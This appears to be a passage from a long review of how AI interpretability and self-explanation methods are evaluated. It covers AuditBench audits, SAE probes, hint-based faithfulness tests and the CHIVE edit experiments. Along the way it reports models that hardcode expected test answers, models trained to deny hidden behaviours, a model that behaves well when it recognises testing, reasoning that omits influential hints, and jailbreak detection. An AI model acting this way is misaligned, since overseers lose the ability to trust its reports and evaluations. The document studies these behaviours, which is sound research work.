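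The limit is more useful for ruling tools out than for predicting how much they will help. A gain of 5 percentage points requires I to be at least 0.005 nats, or about 0.007 bits, while a yes-or-no answer can carry up to one bit. A tool that supplies some information could therefore help a lot or hardly at all. The proof also assumes an ideal investigator, whereas a real one might miss a pattern in the ten decisions until a tool highlights it.

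### Auditing models with implanted behaviours

*AuditBench* lets the investigator ask the model many questions, as in a real audit. Zhong and colleagues object that it is hard to isolate what a white-box tool contributes without limiting the questions or controlling what the models reveal about themselves. The criticism is fair if the aim is to measure the information the tool itself provides. But *AuditBench* measures which tool leads to the right conclusion when questions are allowed, which is what an auditor choosing between tools wants to know.

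Its main models are 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a mid-sized model from Meta. Half learned their hidden behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents that described it. The developers then trained every model not to confess, half with a mild method and half with a stronger one that explicitly penalised confessions. The investigator, a small Anthropic model called Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The developers repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

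With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were all black-box:

| Tool | Success rate | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion | 58.0% | The model continues a piece of raw text outside the chat format |
| User sampling | 53.2% | The model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply |
| Prefilling | 51.6% | The investigator writes the start of the model's answer |

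In each case, a second language model wrote a large, varied set of prompts. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the same three techniques did no better than chat, at about 35%. Most of the benefit therefore came from the quantity and variety of the prompts.

On average, the five white-box tools helped with only one of the four training combinations. They raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the same milder training. After the stronger training, they lowered success by nearly 4 points on both document-trained and conversation-trained models. SAEs gave little benefit on any of the four combinations.

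SAEs did help in one case. Some models were secretly sceptical of AI regulation, and the investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. With SAEs it succeeded in 8 of 16, because features about governance and regulation prompted it to ask about AI policy. However, text completion and prefilling, with the second model writing the prompts, each succeeded in 15 of 16.

The black-box tools also had limits. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points, and 9 of the 12 made the investigator less successful.

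Some tools produced good evidence that the investigator failed to use. One group of models cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into the code. The SAE features pointed to the test formats used in programming competitions, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Another tool altered the models' internal activity to make them more honest. It led them to admit to faults they did not have, and success fell to 22.3% as the investigator followed false leads. *AuditBench* uses the term "tool-to-agent gap" for the difference between what a tool reveals and what an investigator achieves with it. The gap may narrow with more capable investigators, so a low score here is evidence only against using the tool with a small 2025 model.

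### SAEs against ordinary classifiers

Instead of planting a rule, a tester can get right answers by choosing a practical task for which people have already labelled the examples. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 such tasks, including judging whether a headline ran on the front page and whether a sentence is grammatical. They trained probes to do these tasks from a language model's internal activity.

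The main comparison method was logistic regression, a standard formula that multiplies each number in the activity by a weight and adds up the results. The SAE version applied the same formula to the 16 or 128 SAE features that differed most between the two classes. If SAE features correspond to concepts, they should help most when examples are scarce or mislabelled, because a probe that uses them has fewer irrelevant patterns to fit.

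Kantamneni and colleagues designed most of their comparison to imitate an engineer who tries several methods, keeps whichever does best on a set of validation examples, and uses it on new ones. They measured whether adding SAE probes to the available methods improved the final result. With plenty of data, the engineer chose the SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result got slightly worse. With few examples or very unequal classes, the average result did not improve either. In a direct comparison on mislabelled training data, SAE probes did worse than logistic regression.

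They also did worse when the test examples differed from the training examples. One SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The feature's AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations of the same texts, because it responded more to the English words than to their meaning.

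Earlier work had reported a small advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues show how a weak comparison can produce one. SAE probes outperformed simpler methods on 2.2% of datasets when both used the network's activity only at the last word of a text. The figure rose to 19.6% when only the SAE probes used the whole text, and fell to 8.7% when the simpler methods used it too.

The choice of comparison also explains why SAEs look better in one result from *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which scored more than 200 SAEs on eight measures. Probes limited to a few SAE features clearly beat probes limited to the same number of the network's own channels (the individual numbers in its activity). This is good evidence that SAE features isolate concepts better than single channels do, but it does not show that an SAE is the best way to detect a concept, since logistic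 regression can use all the channels at once. Karvonen and colleagues report that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of their tasks.

They also found that the score developers usually use to compare SAE designs is a poor guide to practical value. It measures how accurately an SAE rebuilds the network's activity with a given number of active features. One design, the Matryoshka SAE, learns broad and narrow features together. It was slightly worse than its closest rivals at rebuilding the activity but did best on five of the eight measures, including how cleanly it separated one concept from another.

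### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had put a lot of work into SAEs, so its negative results are especially informative. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAEs could help detect users who want a chatbot to do something harmful. Some of the requests included a jailbreak, which is text designed to get round the model's safeguards. The team trained probes on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. They also included harmless requests that look harmful, such as asking for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question. They predicted that a probe using a few SAE features would work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks than an ordinary linear probe, which weighs all the network's activity.

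The prediction failed. The linear probe was almost perfect on the unfamiliar requests, with an AUC above 0.999. A probe that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. Probes with about 20 features fitted them well but did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar requests. Further training of the SAEs on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. The gap exists partly because SAEs discard relevant information, since even a linear probe did worse when given the SAE's reconstruction of the activity instead of the original.

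SAEs did help the team find a flaw in the data. In an early version, a feature that responded to question marks separated the harmful requests from the harmless ones, and the team then noticed that only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and similar clues before the final comparison, so the linear probe benefited from a discovery made with an SAE, which makes its lead look slightly larger than it should. However, Kantamneni and colleagues could also find flaws of this kind with ordinary classifiers. In one dataset, for example, human texts tended to end in a space and AI-written ones in a full stop. But they also found that a single SAE feature was right considerably more often than logistic regression on sentences that a grammar dataset had labelled wrongly.

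It is unclear how far the result on harmful requests generalises. Smith and colleagues suggest that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would do badly. They say this experiment alone would not have made them change direction, but other groups had found similar failures when using SAEs to remove knowledge from models and to steer their behaviour. They argue that if SAEs were a major advance, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat simpler methods. The team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority but kept them for exploring unexplained behaviour.

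### Judging interpretability by measurable tasks

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's team applied the same reasoning to its whole interpretability programme. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives up the aim of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. It recommends that researchers choose a goal that matters for safety, find a proxy task they can measure on today's models, and try the simplest methods first, such as rewording the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, or training a linear probe. It accepts more complicated methods when they succeed where these fail.

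The main example comes from Anthropic, whose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's tests, apparently because it recognised that it was being tested. When researchers there subtracted a direction in the model's internal activity associated with this recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They had calculated the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better than this simpler method. Subtracting the direction might itself have caused some of the bad behaviour, though Google DeepMind, which acknowledges this possibility, considers it unlikely. Nobody had planted the behaviour, so there was no known answer to check against.

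One objection is that a proxy task can stop tracking the goal, an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise for it. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now". It would score very well on a benchmark full of such models but miss a more careful liar. The team proposes to keep looking for ways the task and the goal could diverge, to test on different data, and to replace the task when necessary. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that supports the change of direction, still describes this as the risk running through the whole approach. The team's remedy is sensible, but it relies on somebody noticing the divergence, which is difficult when the goal concerns future models that nobody can examine yet.

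*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers who try to pursue both understanding and high scores on tasks will end up pursuing only the scores. Google DeepMind replies that a task can measure understanding directly. For example, researchers can try to discover a goal that colleagues have hidden in a model, or predict how a small change to the prompt will alter the model's behaviour.

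The disagreement over basic science is harder to resolve. One reader replied to the post that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for, and would have achieved less if they had considered only plans that would produce useful results within ten years. Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) argues for pursuing full understanding. Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was writing personally, compares current methods to finding a software bug by printing out values one at a time, and a complete account of a network to a debugger, which reveals many wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argues that a complete account is more likely to stay useful when AI systems change, because engineers who know why a safety method works can foresee when it will stop working.

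Google DeepMind concedes that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs and says that some researchers should pursue it. But the team argues that the field probably already has too much of this work, because researchers enjoy following their curiosity. As a safeguard, it suggests that researchers explore freely for about two weeks and then decide deliberately whether to continue. Two weeks is short for basic science, and the team accepts that some areas need longer.

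Gao accepts that this research should be tested. One proposed test replaces a network's real internal activity with the activity that the explanation predicts, and measures how much worse the network performs. By Gao's account, every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now. They have made progress on the weaker tests. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, which are sizeable components, to explain one simple behaviour. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen much smaller parts, though only in models it built from scratch to be simple. One commenter on the post doubts that anyone could ever fully understand a large network, because a person cannot hold that much detail in mind, but still wants most of this research to continue.

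Both sides therefore accept measurement but disagree about how soon a method should have to succeed on a practical task. The pragmatic standard is right for a company deciding whether to buy or rely on a tool today. It is much less suitable for judging a young line of research, since a method that loses to logistic regression this year may improve.

### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

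Tests with planted rules are convincing only if tools perform similarly on faults that nobody planted. Planted faults may be easier to find. *AuditBench* cites evidence that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and readable part of its internal activity, whereas a fault that emerges during ordinary training may be more spread out. Google DeepMind has a similar worry about an experiment in which teams searched for a hidden goal. The training data available to the teams included obviously suspicious documents, so some successful methods amounted to a sophisticated text search.

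Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. *AuditBench* trained its models to deny what they were doing, whereas a model with an accidental fault may describe it freely when asked. The rules in *Pando* are arbitrary, such as rejecting cars by colour and seating capacity. A natural fault is more likely to involve concepts the model already had, which a ready-made SAE might have features for.

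In *AuditBench*, average success across tools was 51.3% on the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% on the hardest, although the hidden behaviours were the same. White-box tools helped on only one combination, so a company that tested its auditing tool on faults planted in only one way could reach the wrong conclusion about whether to use it.

Google DeepMind considers planted behaviours good enough for studying one specific property at a time, but is less optimistic about building a model that represents misaligned future systems in general. A safety audit could therefore reasonably plant several kinds of fault using several training methods, and compare the tool's success rate on each with that of an investigator who only asks questions. A tool that fails to beat plain questioning on all of them should not be included in the audit. One that succeeds still needs to be tested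 on accidental faults confirmed by other means.

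## Testing whether an explanation predicts what the model will do

Testers rarely have a model with a known fault, but they can always change a model's input and see what it does. Suppose an explanation says that a loan was refused because of missed payments. A reader would expect the model to approve the same applicant with a clean payment record, and the bank can run that application through the model to check. Counterfactual simulatability is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's output on changed inputs like this one.

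### Turning the idea into a score

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, worked out a procedure for language models that explain their own answers:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer and its explanation.
2. Have a language model write about ten related questions that the explanation seems to cover.
3. Ask people what the explanation implies the model will answer to each one. They may use common knowledge to fill gaps, and they set aside questions on which the explanation implies nothing.
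4. Put the remaining questions to the model and compare its answers with the predictions.

If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will predict that it also says penguins can fly. The procedure gives two scores:

- Precision = correct predictions / questions on which the explanation implies an answer
- Generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of those questions

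Suppose an explanation of a loan refusal implies what the model will decide on eight altered applications. If the model makes the implied decision on six of them, the explanation's precision is 0.75. Its generality is low if the eight applications differ from one another only in the number of missed payments.

Chen and colleagues found a precision of about 80% on yes-or-no questions for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, compared with about 50% for random guessing. In one failure, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco seldom eat pork, then said it was not hard to find pork belly there. Reasoning written before the answer was no more precise than explanations written afterwards. Precision also barely correlated (0.012) with how plausible people found an explanation, so training models to write explanations that people like may not make the explanations more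 accurate.

Precision alone doesn't show what the explanation contributed, because anyone who knows lending could predict many of a loan model's decisions without it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore has the observer predict twice, first from the original question and answer, and then with the explanation added. The difference in accuracy is the explanation's effect.

By this stricter measure, self-explanations can help. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), the explanations raised the accuracy of other language models' predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points for every model tested. For the best models, they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. The models were explaining classifications of tabular data, which is close to the loan case but very different from an open-ended conversation.

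### What successful predictions leave open

An explanation can predict a model's behaviour well and still misdescribe its cause. If salary and bank deposits rise and fall together, an explanation that names salary will predict the decisions of a loan model that only uses deposits. The explanation fails once the tester changes one without the other, so the test result depends on which changes the tester tries. Chen and colleagues accept this limit and say that the people who use or build a model should choose the changes that matter to them.

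Even an explanation that holds after every change is only a claim about inputs and outputs. It doesn't identify the parts of the network that produce the behaviour, which an engineer would need to know to fix them. Conversely, a model's weights are a perfectly faithful account of it, as Chen and colleagues point out, but nobody can read them and predict an answer.

A mistaken prediction does not always mean the explanation is bad, either. Suppose a model's explanation states that omnivores can use chopsticks. A reader who knows that pigs are omnivores will expect the model to answer yes when asked whether pigs can use them. If the model wrongly classifies pigs as herbivores, it will answer no without contradicting its explanation. Chen and colleagues still count this as a failure, because checking which facts the model has wrong for every question would be slow and difficult.

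### Tests with planted hints

Most tests of self-explanations plant a hint in the prompt. The tester asks a multiple-choice question with and without a line such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)". If the model switches to A when the hint is present, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful account of the model's reasoning should mention the hint.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) drew attention to this method by showing that such cues swayed models whose visible reasoning never mentioned them. Lanham and colleagues (2023) instead altered the reasoning itself, by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it, and checked whether the answer changed. They found that the answer's dependence on the reasoning varied greatly between tasks, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) adds that, in this line of research,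 doubts about faithfulness are greater for larger models, and reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer.

The usual score for a hint test is

Acknowledgement rate = switches to the hinted answer where the reasoning credits the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

*CRoS* (2026) uses only hints that point to a wrong answer, on questions the model gets right without help, so that the model's ordinary mistakes are not counted as effects of the hint. It also uses open-ended questions, because a model can pick a hinted multiple-choice option by luck.

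Young tested 12 openly available reasoning models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged the hints in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. Earlier work had reported 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Models also acknowledged some kinds of hint more often than others, with a rate of 53.9% for a user's stated opinion but only 35.5% for an answer the model had supposedly given earlier.

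These rates are for the reasoning, which many users never read. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning referred to the hint but the answer text did not. The study identified references by matching keywords, so this figure includes passing references that do not admit any influence.

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports a lower rate, with models mentioning the hint unprompted in 20.7% of trials. When asked afterward whether they had noticed it, they said yes 99.4% of the time. However, the 20.7% covers all trials in which the hint could have influenced the answer, including those in which the model ignored it and so had nothing to disclose.

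### Hint tests on recent models

Anthropic has written in its reports on new models that hint tests no longer work because its models have largely stopped following hints. Redwood Research checked this on 30 models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and several versions of Gemini, and found that all of them still sometimes followed wrong hints. The GPT-5.6 models did so relatively often and rarely mentioned it.

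All 30 models were more likely to credit a wrong hint than a correct one, typically by 34 percentage points. Part of this gap is an artefact because a model that gets a question wrong once may get it right on a second try without using the hint. When Redwood Research excluded questions that a model had ever answered correctly without the hint, the typical gap fell to 19 points.

The rates are uncertain. For the newest models, developers reveal only a summary of the reasoning, which may have left out a hint that the full text mentioned. The scores also depend on which language model judges the reasoning. Claude 3 Opus found far fewer acknowledgements than Claude Opus 4.8 in the same DeepSeek-R1 transcripts, and Redwood Research could not reproduce the published results for DeepSeek-R1. Young classified one set of cases in three ways and got rates up to 12.9 points apart. A company can reasonably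 compare models when one judge has scored them all in the same way, but it should not use rates from someone else's study to set a pass mark.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested a situation closer to how companies use AI agents. The cue was evidence of the user's preferences, such as political views. It appeared either in the user's message or in material that a software tool returned, and either as a plain summary or as raw emails and notes from which the model had to infer the preference. They measured two rates:

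- Verbalised commitment = share of answers matching the preference where the reasoning states a decision to tailor the answer
- Unverbalised adoption = share of all answers matching the preference × (1 − verbalised commitment)

If half of all answers match the preference and the decision appears in the reasoning for 60% of those, unverbalised adoption is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. Unverbalised adoption was 3 to 21 points higher on all 15 models when the cue came through a tool. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. Asking them to attribute information to its source narrowed it on seven models and widened it on four. A bank that tested its assistant only with hints typed into the chat could therefore overestimate how much the assistant discloses about the influence of a customer file it retrieved.

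### Why good results on hints may not carry over

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models to write reasoning that would let a second model predict their answers to altered questions. In one version, they altered the question by removing a hint. In the other, a language model wrote a related question, such as one asking for the least of something instead of the most.

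Training improved the second model's score by about 35 points with hints and by about 2 points with the related questions. These figures are not on the same scale, since the first combines the share of hint effects detected with the share of false alarms avoided, while the second is plain accuracy. But other results also show a contrast between the two. On two of the four sets of related questions, the improvement came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, not from better reasoning. Training on one kind of alteration also did not carry over to the other. Even among hints, training helped much less when the hint opposed an answer than when it supported one.

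A hint is an easy case because there is one obvious cause, which the model can learn to look for and mention. In ordinary use, an answer may depend on something less obvious, such as the order of a list or the name of a variable. A high acknowledgement rate therefore shows only that the model reports that kind of hint, although a low rate is good evidence that its reasoning leaves out things that matter.

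Herrewijnen and colleagues also object to current tests of self-explanations because language models can give different answers and explanations each time they run on the same input. A single run is therefore weak evidence, and a tester has to sample many responses before and after each change.

### CHIVE: experiments on behaviour nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system that does this for behaviour that arises in ordinary conversations. The work came from Anthropic and its fellowship programme in August 2026. The system, called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), has four stages:

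1. **Sampling.** The model under study answers each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. **Screening.** An investigating model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt. It then writes a yes-or-no question that detects the behaviour in a single response. This question stays fixed for the rest of the investigation.
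3. **Prompt edits.** The investigator changes the prompt, collects 30 new responses, and has another model apply the fixed question to each. It runs about 10 to 15 such experiments and writes an explanation.
4. **Verification.** A judge model scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the explanation. Karvonen and colleagues average five such scores and keep investigations that reach at least 8.

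An investigation costs roughly $1 to $2 in fees for the investigating model, excluding the cost of running the model under study. The more thorough version averaged $1.90, including $0.96 for experiments and $0.75 for verification. Using a cheaper investigating model cut the cost by more than 90%.

In one investigation, a user had asked Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script. The script contained a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down, and adds min. For randomNum(10, 2), the first two steps give a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a result from 2 to 11. Gemma described the range as 2 to 9. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, and CHIVE tried to find out why:

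| Change to the prompt | Responses with the mistake |
|---|---|
| None | 26 of 30 (87%) |
| Both parameters renamed, to a and b | 1 of 30 (3%) |
| Only max renamed, to a | About 17% |
| Only min renamed, to offset | About 7% |
| Parameters renamed upper and lower | About 57% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | About 93% |
| Comment added on what the parameters do | About 73% |
| Gemma asked to look for bugs | About 43% |

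The explanation was that the names max and min together suggest the limits of a range, and that Gemma follows the names instead of the arithmetic. The first part has strong support. As it predicts, other names that suggest limits also cause the mistake, and neutral names do not. The experiments do not show what happens inside Gemma, and Karvonen and colleagues say they use "explanation" only for claims about behaviour.

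The investigator's written conclusions are less reliable than its measurements. It said the idea that Gemma was avoiding mention of a bug had been refuted, even though asking for bugs had cut the mistake by 44 points. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the explanations to be partly wrong, so they score tools only against the measured effects of the edits.

To do this, they turn the experiments into claims that a particular edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points, and false if it was at most 15. They discard the claims in between, which would include the one about the request to look for bugs. This gap reduces the risk of a wrong label, because the measured difference between two batches of 30 responses can easily be off by 10 points or more by chance. The false claims are hard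 to spot because the investigator thought each of those edits was worth trying.

They also removed claims if the cause was vague, the edit changed several things at once, or the result did not recur when an agent repeated the edit. For Gemma, 1,408 investigations produced 4,433 claims, of which 1,294 remained.

### Three tools that read internal activity

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test whether white-box tools help someone predict the effect of an edit. Claude Opus 4.8 read the conversation and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It could also make up to five calls to one of three tools:

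- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity.
- A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) writes a description of the model's activity at a chosen word.
- An SAE lists the features active at a chosen word, with their labels.

None of the tools improved the predictions. The table gives the AUC for claims about Gemma, where guessing gives 0.5:

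| Predicting model | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

The result held for a second model under study, for a model that reasons before answering, and for the full set of claims without the quality filters. Allowing two or ten tool calls instead of five made no difference, nor did reading more or fewer words per call. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 try overnight to improve the instructions and settings for each tool, without success. All four researchers had worked on activation oracles and three on NLAs, so they had no obvious interest in a negative result.

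The tools did change individual predictions, improving some and worsening others. In one case, Gemma requested data about the Twitch streamer xqc, whom the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default setting in a seemingly unrelated part of the prompt. The NLA's descriptions at the name were about listing famous streamers, which led Opus to predict that editing that part of the prompt would have no effect. Without the NLA, Opus had noticed that the name appeared only in that setting and predicted correctly.

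The NLA's descriptions often mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. With the NLA, Opus more often predicted that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy on true claims fell from 73% to 63%, while its accuracy on false claims rose from 74% to 81%.

Similar tools have helped to find planted behaviour, although in *AuditBench* how much they helped depended on the training method. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted behaviour often stands out because it appears in the model's internal activity as a concept missing from the prompt. Natural behaviour is usually caused by something in the prompt, which the predictor can already read.

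CHIVE acknowledges several limits. Anyone with access to the model can answer the test's questions by running the edit, so they are a stand-in for cases where no clean edit exists, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. CHIVE also selects behaviour with causes that prompt edits can isolate, which probably favours a predictor who only reads the conversation. The predictor was not allowed to change the model's internal activity, because this would come close to running the experiment, so the result does not apply to tools that work by changing that activity. The best achievable score is also unknown, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit.

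Defenders of these tools often say the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses, not to choose between them. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a behaviour, and gave older Claude models only a description of each behaviour. The models named the published cause within their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The test covered only four cases, and someone who already knew each cause wrote the descriptions, but it suggests that such tools should have to outperform simply asking a model to guess the cause.

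### Training models to predict their own behaviour

CHIVE's claims can also be used as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change their behaviour. Both became much better at predicting the effects of edits from unseen investigations, including investigations that used a different source of conversations. They also improved on hint tests, which were not part of their training. This transfer is broader than what Hase and Potts found.

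The trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did when it read the same conversations. To test whether they used private knowledge of their own workings, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama model of similar size on claims about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own. The training seems to teach facts about how a model behaves, which another model can learn equally well. Earlier studies of such private knowledge have had conflicting results, and one found it in hint tests with the same pair of models.

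Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits, but they made strong models' predictions less accurate because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. A model's ordinary reasoning can mislead in the same way. When a user asked Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14, it chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its reasoning attributed the choice to the show's popularity. The show was first in the list, and when CHIVE moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

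### Agents that explain other models

Some companies may soon hand the whole task to an AI agent that runs explanation tools on a model and describes the results in plain language. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark for such agents, called CRAFTER-XAI-Bench. The agent explains the decisions of three programs that play Crafter, a survival game. One program seeks diamonds, another hoards items, and the third avoids attacking monsters.

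An evaluating model reads the explanation and writes five predictions, each giving a change to the game and the action that should follow. The benchmark then makes each change and runs the program. The score is the share of correct predictions, averaged over 41 scenarios. Agents that used a language model without checking its claims scored between 0.14 and 0.18, although their explanations scored 0.96 or more for fluency. A dashboard of raw tool outputs scored 0.20.

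Kim and colleagues' method, FAX, scored 0.46. It splits a draft explanation into separate claims, tests the doubtful ones by changing the game and running the program, and removes those that fail. An agent told to reflect on its draft without running these tests scored only 0.18. FAX has an advantage because it checks its claims much as the benchmark scores them. Each explanation is also scored on different predictions, so a method could score higher by making simpler claims.

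Kim and colleagues chose an unfamiliar game because general knowledge can raise scores on tests that use standard tabular data. An agent that has never examined a bank's loan model could say that the model refuses people with missed payments, and most predictions based on that explanation would be correct. A bank should therefore include in its tests some applications on which the model's decision would surprise an experienced lender, such as a refusal despite a clean record. Hase and Potts took a similar precaution by keeping only related questions on which the model under study and the predicting model disagreed about the right answer.

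## Designing a study with human participants

An explanation can predict a loan model's behaviour accurately and still leave the bank's loan officers making the same mistakes. To find out whether it helps them, the bank has to run an experiment comparing the decisions of people who see the explanation with those of people who don't.

### Participants

The bank can study its own loan officers or paid volunteers. Loan officers will use the tool, so results from them apply directly, but a bank may have only a few dozen loan officers, and they have other work to do. Researchers who tested explanation tools with professional fraud analysts wrote on AIhub in 2023 that fitting the study around the analysts' daily work caused many logistical problems.

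Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, recruited 200 volunteers through an online platform and paid each £3 for a planned 20-minute session. But volunteers cannot notice when an explanation contradicts what a lender has learned in ten years on the job. People with a technical background also respond to explanations differently from others, so Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, want testers to ask participants whether they have one.

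### A real or a simplified task

In forward simulation, a common simplified task, participants see an explanation and predict what the AI will decide. In the real task, they make the decision themselves with the AI's help. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested both tasks with the same simulated AI and got different results.

The AI judged from photographs of meals whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. It gave one of two kinds of explanation, either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. Every participant who received explanations saw both kinds, one in each half of the session. The AI misjudged a quarter of the meals.

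| | Predicting the AI's answer (183 people) | Judging the meal with the AI's help (65 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred explanation | Similar meals (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| More trusted explanation | Similar meals (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 40% with similar meals, 41% with ingredients | 63% with similar meals, 48% with ingredients |

A company that ran only the simplified study would have concluded that people prefer explanations that show similar meals, and that they perform equally well with explanations that list ingredients. In the real task, people preferred the ingredient lists but were much better at catching the AI's mistakes when they saw similar meals.

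Buçinca and colleagues think the difference comes from mental effort. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but when judging a meal they can ignore it and accept the AI's answer. The researchers found some support for this when they asked 11 people to do the real task while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the simplified task, perhaps because talking about the explanations made them pay attention. Eleven people are too few to confirm this, but a tester should avoid asking participants to think aloud in sessions that measure performance.

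The experiments covered only one topic. The tasks also differed in what participants knew, since people predicting the AI's answer already knew the meal's true fat content. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same setup and got the same main results.

Simplified tasks can still rule out a bad explanation cheaply. Baer and colleagues argue that an explanation that cannot help people predict what the AI will do in a controlled setting is unlikely to improve their decisions in practice. A bank could therefore try several explanations on volunteers with a simplified task, keep those that help, and test them on loan officers with real files.

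Testing people on the real task requires files for which the tester knows the right decision, and these are hard to get in lending. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), the report of a seminar on evaluating explanations, points out that a bank never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The tester can use loans that the bank granted, although these exclude the riskiest applicants, or plant errors in the files and ask loan officers to find them.

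### The conditions to compare

A full study has four conditions, and a tester assigns people to them at random:

| Condition | What the loan officer sees | What the comparison with the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | The application | – |
| AI without explanation | The application and the model's recommendation | The benefit of the recommendation |
| Placebo explanation | The same, with an explanation that carries no information | The effect of being given any explanation |
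| Real explanation | The same, with the tool's explanation | The benefit of what the explanation says |

Leaving out a condition can make an explanation look much better than it is. In the study of meals, people judged 46% of the meals correctly without AI, 68% with the AI's answers alone, and 74% with both answers and explanations. A tester who compared only the first and last groups would have seen a gain of 28 percentage points, of which the explanations contributed 6. The tester should also report how accurate the AI is by itself. The AI in this study was right about 75% of the time, so people with explanations did no better than if they had accepted every answer.

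Even the benefit of the recommendation can be partly psychological. In *AI enhances our performance* (2023), participants worked faster and better when they believed an AI was helping them, although the AI was fake and the experimenters had told them to expect it to perform badly.

The bank may want to add a fifth condition with a cheaper alternative to the explanation, such as a list of the entries furthest from the average. This would test whether the bank could get the same benefit for less money, while the placebo tests whether the explanation's content matters.

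### Placebo explanations

The idea of a placebo explanation comes from an experiment at a library copying machine. Researchers asked people in the queue to let them go first. When the request was small, 60% of people agreed if given no reason, 94% if told the researchers were in a rush, and 93% if told only that the researchers had to make copies. The last reason gave no new information, since everyone in the queue had to make copies.

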